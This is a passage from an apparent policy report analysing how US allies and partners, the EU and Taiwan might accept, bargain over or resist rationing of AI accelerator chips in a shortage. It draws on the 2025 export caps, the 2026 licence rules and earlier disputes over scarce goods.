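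The oil treaty's penalty would be worth keeping in some form. If members agreed to report their chips or to reserve 5% of their cloud capacity, officials could calculate each country's share as if it had kept that promise. A country that had reserved nothing would get no extra chips to make up for it. This is easier than punishing a government during a crisis.

The 7% and 12% triggers would need to change, because losing Taiwan's plants would exceed both immediately, while in a fast-growing market buyers could be badly short without reaching either. The procedure is more useful. Neutral staff would declare the emergency, and members would need a large majority to stop the sharing. But 24 days would be too slow if finished stocks might last only two weeks. There is also no chip agency whose staff could declare the emergency. If BIS did so alone, partners would reasonably suspect that American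 needs had influenced the timing.

Membership of the committee could follow the model of the metals conference. The main countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would have strong claims to a seat, and a few of the largest buyers would join them. Smaller countries could ask for a hearing. American dominance alone would not make the committee unworkable, since the United States received 78% of the molybdenum in the conference's first allocation, more than its 70% share of chip purchases in the worked example.

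The sulphur arrangement shows how BIS could help enforce the committee's shares, by licensing exports only in the agreed proportions. This would stop one country from taking another's chips, but buyers would still have to find a seller and an affordable price. The oil treaty ties the price of shared oil to comparable commercial deals, which is fair to sellers but would do little to help a poor country if the market price of an accelerator had risen tenfold.

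Finally, both schemes depended on regular reports. IEA members collect data from oil companies in normal times as well as in emergencies, and the metals committees sent questionnaires to as many as seventy countries. Chip-buying governments have nothing similar. The eCFR's *General procedures* also requires the US Commerce Department to write a plan stating the objective and the goods involved before it uses its own power to allocate materials. Officials could draft most of that plan and start collecting base-period figures before any shortage began.

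## How allies and partners would respond

No government has had to accept a ration of AI chips, so any account of how allies would respond is inference. The best evidence is how they reacted to the caps of January 2025, a US order in June 2026 that briefly cut off access to two leading AI models, and the licences of November 2026.

### Objections to the 2025 caps

The European Commission's technology and trade chiefs objected on the day the White House announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". It argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest. The Biden administration had a week left in office, and the two officials said they looked forward to dealing with the next one.

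The Baltic foreign ministers also complained, warning of "artificial divisions" in the single market and harm to their countries' AI industries in the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. Neither statement threatened retaliation or asked first-tier members such as Germany to share their chips. In February, members of the European Parliament put a formal question to the Commission about the damage to the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

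Poland's government also objected. Countries like Poland could raise their caps only by negotiating with Washington (Fortune, 2025). But Polish officials had said their country was using less than a tenth of its cap, so it had little need for a higher one.

Switzerland and Israel, which are outside the EU, sought better treatment from American officials. India signed a joint statement with the United States in February 2025 that promised a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India but did not promise a specific number of chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in March that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July, after BIS had dropped the caps, Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips.

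None of these governments obtained a higher tier or a larger cap before BIS dropped the caps for everyone in May. BIS cited the harm to relations with the countries it had demoted, so their objections may have helped, but Nvidia and the cloud companies were also lobbying against the caps.

These mild reactions are weak evidence of how governments would respond in a shortage. In January 2025 most middle-tier countries could still buy all the chips they wanted, and their governments had until 2027 to get the rule changed. A government would be less patient if its hospitals could not replace broken chips.

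### The five countries named in November 2026

The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 have mostly cooperated so far. A Thai vice minister said Thailand was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at its data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore defended its reputation and asked US officials for details. It wants legitimate companies to keep their access to chips (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

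Indonesia is reviewing the rule, and analysts there have warned of harm to investment, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). It had already helped with enforcement. Earlier in 2026, as part of an inquiry the FBI requested, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, the company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and found empty server racks.

Brazil's government is also assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres it encourages through a programme called Redata.

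Malaysia probably has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply even before the rule took effect. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects.

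Malaysia has since ordered those projects not to do business with Megaspeed and six related companies, which the United States blacklisted in November. But The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that officials lack complete records of who is importing the chips, and Johari asked Washington for a list. Under a rationing plan, Malaysia could not check who had received its share without knowing who the buyers were.

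On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he would accept a US condition that chips made by American companies in Malaysia be exported only to the United States. But he would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. BIS's November rule covers chips going into Malaysia, so Anwar was probably describing a demand from wider trade talks.

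If the condition works as he described, it would matter a great deal in a shortage. For example, any accelerators exported from the advanced packaging plant Intel has been building in Penang would have to go to the United States, even if Singapore or Japan had a ration to fill.

None of the five governments is known to have threatened countermeasures. But a licence requirement is much easier to accept than a ration, because companies in these countries can still apply for as many chips as they want, and their governments can hope that cooperation will speed up approvals. If there were few chips to license, cooperation would help them much less.

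### The cut-off of June 2026

The closest real case of a sudden cut-off involved AI models, not chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the order was prompted by a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from Americans, so it switched off the models for everyone.

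On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the leading models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. They say users and governments are looking for guarantees, backups and other suppliers.

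They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo did not begin offering services until 2016. Allies can reduce their dependence on the United States, but in that case doing so took far longer than a one-year chip shortage would last.

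The June case differs from a chip shortage. Anthropic could switch off its models because they ran on computers it controlled, whereas a German hospital that owns its chips could keep using them. American users lost the models too, so allies could not say that Americans had taken their share. Access returned after 19 days, which left governments little time to do more than complain. A chip ration would do its harm more slowly but last longer, so allies would have time to use whatever leverage they had.

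Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders, keep models with published weights as a backup, and pool capacity with their neighbours. Most of these remedies require chips, so a country that responded to the events of June 2026 by planning its own data centre would be especially exposed if the shortage began before its chips arrived.

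### Accepting the ration or bargaining for a better one

A country that buys few AI chips would probably accept its ration. New Zealand, for example, would gain few chips from a dispute with Washington and might need American help with something else in the same crisis. Poland and the Baltic states would have a stronger reason to accept, because they rely on the United States for defence against Russia. Rationing would mainly hurt their AI companies, which would have to wait for chips or rent them at high prices.

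Poland might still ask for a better tier. Take the earlier example in which 200,000 chips are available and middle-tier purchases count at half weight. Poland normally buys 5,000:

| Situation | Poland's chips |
|---|---|
| The whole middle tier counts at half weight | 530 |
| Poland alone moves to the first tier | 1,050 |
| Every middle-tier country moves to the first tier | 1,000 |

If Poland alone moved up a tier, its ration would roughly double. But if every other middle-tier country also negotiated a move up, Poland would get the same ration as under equal cuts, despite its investments or policy concessions.

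In a shortage, raising Poland's cap would leave fewer chips for Germany, which was not the case in 2025, so allies would have reason to lobby against one another. Those with something Washington wanted quickly would do best. The Gulf states could offer money and electricity, as they did in 2025, and Malaysia could offer stricter customs checks. Countries that supply what chip plants need would have the strongest position.

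### Withholding inputs

Four countries besides the United States supply inputs that would be very hard to replace. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Country | What it could hold back | When it would hurt | Possible US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing advanced chips, and their maintenance | Months for maintenance, a year or more for new machines | Withhold American parts for the machines |
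| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals for chipmaking and insulating film for packaging | Months, as stocks run out | Restrict chip designs, software and equipment |
| South Korea | Memory, and Samsung's logic chips and packaging | Weeks | Restrict equipment for Korean companies' plants, including those in China |
| Taiwan | TSMC's engineers and manufacturing know-how | Immediately, if allies are trying to move production | Reduce economic or military support |

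Japan has used its position against another US ally before. In July 2019, it tightened controls on exports of three chip and display materials to South Korea, during a dispute over Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work in the Second World War. Sellers could still ship the materials, but they needed individual licences. South Korea's plants kept running, and the country began making more of the materials itself. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after relations had improved.

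An ally unhappy with its ration would probably do something similar, slowing its supplies rather than stopping them. South Korea could quietly ask Samsung to fill Korean orders first, and the US would have trouble proving it. A Dutch delay in shipping ASML's machines would be a weaker threat at first, because plants that already have the machines can run for a long time without new ones. The delay would also prolong the shortage for the Netherlands itself.

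South Korea shows why a formula for sharing chips might not be enough to secure cooperation. Suppose it normally bought 30,000 accelerators a year, and that in a shortage its plants made half of the 200,000 still available. If every country's supply were cut by the same 80%, South Korea would receive 6,000. If it kept everything its plants made, it would have 100,000, or 50,000 if American retaliation halved their output.

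South Korea's main reasons to share would therefore lie outside the formula. Korean plants need American equipment and software, and many of the chips would be American designs that Samsung could not simply sell to someone else. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence against North Korea. But it could make at least some chips without an American designer's permission, because it has its own chip designers. Rebellions, a Korean start-up, has designed an accelerator for Samsung's 4-nanometre process.

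South Korea's leverage as a memory supplier could also prove greater than it looks. Micron, the only large American supplier, has major plants in Taiwan and might lose output in the same emergency. If chip packaging then recovered faster than memory production, the United States would need SK Hynix and Samsung even more than it does now.

### Keeping chips already in the country

Governments could also block exports of chips on their territory, or reserve computing time for their own users. Germany took the first approach with medical masks in March 2020, when it banned most exports and held up a truck carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland. It lifted the ban about two weeks later, after the EU had introduced common export controls.

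In September 2025 the Dutch government went further and used a 1952 emergency supply law to take control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. It feared that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The law gave it power over the company's decisions, but Nexperia's customers still needed chips from the Chinese plant.

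A similar problem could arise with accelerators. American cloud companies own many of the chips in Europe. If Germany reserved the chips in Germany for German users, the companies would still control the software and customer accounts, and might build their next data centres elsewhere. Polish customers of the same data centres would lose access, which would lead to a dispute inside the EU.

This option would mainly suit Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and other countries that already have many chips. A country whose first large data centre was still empty would have no chips to keep.

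### Chinese chips and domestic production

Some countries would turn to Chinese chips, but there would be few to buy. Huawei's reported production target for 2026 would equal about 475,000 H100s. That is about two-thirds of the low estimate for production outside Taiwan in the first year of a shortage, and less than a tenth of the high estimate. Chinese companies would want nearly all of Huawei's chips, because the shortage would cut off their imports from Nvidia too.

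The most likely buyers of Chinese chips would be middle-tier countries that do not rely on the United States for their defence. Malaysia has refused to exclude Chinese investors, which helps keep this option open. When EU deliveries of Covid-19 vaccines were slow in early 2021, Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines while still taking its share of the EU's. A country could do the same with chips, although it would have to adapt its software to Huawei's hardware.

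The risk of buying from Huawei would also depend on what caused the shortage. After an earthquake, the risk would be mainly commercial and legal. If China had caused the shortage by blockading Taiwan, close US allies would be very unlikely to buy its chips, and Washington would probably punish other countries that did. China could also withhold its chips. Woodward and Rogoyski make this point about countries that rely on Chinese models as insurance against American pressure.

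Building capacity at home would be slower. Japan has spent heavily on Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aimed to make 2-nanometre chips in volume in 2027. Few other countries could afford such a project, and it would take time to reach useful volumes. Countries could build new data centres more quickly, but they would still need chips to run them.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries could reasonably aim to run AI models on their own computers, but not to train models as advanced as the leaders'. The cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them. For a middle-sized ally, a chip-packaging line might therefore be a better investment than a complete chip plant. Packaging is likely to be the bottleneck, and a country with packaging capacity could trade it for chips.

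### Buying together and the EU's crisis powers

Small countries could get better terms by buying as a group, and the EU has a law that allows for it. The EU Chips Act of 2023 lets the Council, which represents the member governments, declare a crisis if a chip shortage seriously threatens critical sectors such as health, energy and defence. The Commission has to propose it, and a declaration lasts up to 12 months before the Council has to extend it. During a crisis the Commission can:

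- require companies in the chip supply chain to report what they can produce and what is disrupting them;
- order certain chip plants to fill orders for critical sectors before all others;
- buy chips for member states that ask it to.

The priority orders would do little to secure accelerators. They apply to plants that have a special status under the act or that accepted the obligation in return for public money, and Europe has hardly any plants that could make such chips. The plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older types, used mainly in cars and industrial equipment. The Commission could not give a priority order to a plant in South Korea or Arizona.

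Joint purchasing would be more useful. The EU could negotiate one ration with Washington and divide it up itself, which would avoid repeating the 2025 split between member states. It did something similar with Covid-19 vaccines, offering each member a share based on its population, though population would be a poor basis for dividing AI chips. Some members turned down part of their vaccine share and ran short when deliveries were late. In April 2021 most of the others gave up some doses for the five countries in greatest need, but Austria, Czechia and Slovenia did not.

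Members would also have to agree to declare the crisis, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. The 17 members on the European Parliament's list of capped countries have only about 30% of the population, and the ten first-tier members are too few, so each group would need the other's support to activate the powers. Germany and France would have to prefer a common European share to a separate deal with Washington.

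The EU did not declare a crisis during the Nexperia shortage, so its crisis powers remained untested. The Commission has since promoted a revision, Chips Act 2.0, and sent an official to present it to Taiwanese companies in September 2026. A revised act would help more in an accelerator shortage if it let the Commission reserve computing time in European data centres, where most of the EU's usable chips would be.

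### Taiwan

If a shortage began in Taiwan, Taiwan would be both the source of the disruption and a first-tier ally asking for a ration of chips.

Taiwan's partners already want it to make more chips abroad. The US commerce secretary said in late August or early September 2026 that tariffs were coming for companies that do not make chips in the country, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). Taiwan's economy minister said Taiwanese companies planned to invest another $20 billion in the United States. An executive at ASE, the world's largest chip packaging and testing company, agreed that production had to spread and said, "I don't think we have a choice".

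Chip plants outside Taiwan would make a shortage less severe for its allies. They might also weaken the allies' reasons to defend Taiwan, where people often call the chip industry a "silicon shield". This concern helps explain why Taiwan's government rejected an American proposal in 2025 to split production of chips for the US market evenly between the two countries.

Taiwan has been reluctant to use chip exports as leverage. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its unofficial embassy, then reversed the decision two days later (The Straits Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Its foreign minister said that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests.

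In June 2026, during trade talks with the United States, Taiwan was considering restrictions on AI chip sales to all customers in China. Sending the chips there without permission broke US rules but was not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers with other offences, such as falsifying documents. If Taiwan required its own licences for these exports, it would have more say over where the chips go. In a shortage, it could use similar powers to help carry out an allied plan for rationing any chips still leaving the island, or to bargain for a better share.

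Once its plants had stopped, Taiwan would have little production left to withhold. It would still have TSMC's engineers, and its allies would need their knowledge to expand production in Arizona and elsewhere. In return for their help, the government might ask for weapons, chips, or a promise that production would return to the island. It could negotiate fairly freely after an earthquake. Its position would be much weaker during a blockade, because it imports nearly all its energy and would need its allies to get supplies through.

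Taiwan's own ration would also be hard to deliver. Ships and aircraft might be unable to reach the island, and power cuts might keep data centres offline, when its armed forces urgently needed computing power. Allies could reserve chips for Taiwan in Japan or the United States instead. But Taiwan would connect to those chips mainly through undersea cables, which an attacker could cut.

### Which tier would resist more

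In 2025 the middle tier had more reason to object, but in a shortage the first tier might object more strongly. In the example with equal cuts, the first tier would lose 160,000 chips a year and the middle tier 80,000. First-tier companies would also have planned on being able to buy freely.

First-tier governments also have more ways to respond. They include all four countries in the table of inputs, and several host large numbers of chips. But they would have more to lose from a lasting quarrel, and they could expect a seat on any committee that set the rations, so they would probably try to change the plan from inside before working against it.

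Middle-tier countries would have less influence over the plan and less reason to stay in it. Many could do little to hurt the United States, but they could buy from Huawei, tolerate smuggling or stop reporting their chips. Countries such as Poland would probably stay even with a poor ration, because they depend on American defence.

The EU makes it harder to treat the two tiers separately. Suppose Washington offered the Netherlands a generous ration to keep access to ASML's machines and gave Poland a small one. Poland could press the Dutch government, which controls exports of the machines, to hold out for a better European share. The Dutch would then have to choose between their own ration and their standing in the EU.

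### Compliance or a broken coalition

One view is that allies would comply because they depend on American chips, models and military protection. Recent events mostly support this. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 after long pressure from Washington. The five countries named in November 2026 promised stricter checks or began reviewing the rule, and Malaysia told its data centres to comply before it received official instructions.

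But in all of these cases, cooperation helped maintain access to American technology. In a severe shortage, an ally could follow every rule and still receive very little. It would still depend on American technology but gain less from cooperating. The experience with GPS also suggests that a government can accept American control for years while funding an alternative.

Past quarrels over scarce goods do not quite support the opposing view either, which is that unequal rations would break up the coalition needed to restore production. In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's agreement, blocked AstraZeneca from sending 250,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine to Australia. Australia asked the Commission to review the decision but continued to cooperate with the EU. South Korea and Japan remained US allies throughout their dispute over chip materials.

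However, allies could stay in the coalition and still slow the recovery. Restoring production would require South Korea to put foreign orders on scarce packaging lines, Taiwan to send engineers abroad and the Netherlands to decide whose plant got the next machine. Each could delay the work by months while meeting its formal promises. Such delays seem more likely than an open break and could do nearly as much damage.

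The resentment an unequal ration caused would probably depend on what the extra chips were for. A Korean government could explain to voters why an American military hospital came first, but it would find it much harder to explain why American companies were training new chatbots while Korean hospitals could not replace failed chips.

Most allies would probably comply for the first few months because they would have no other supplier. After that, the United States would have good reason to offer chips to the few countries that could speed up the recovery, in return for their cooperation. Suppose that, under equal cuts, it gave 20,000 of its 140,000 chips to South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. If it received its usual 70% of any additional production, it would get those chips back once their help had raised output by about 29,000 a year, or 14%. Packaging equipment takes seven months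 or more to arrive, so that increase would be difficult in the first year but quite plausible in the second.
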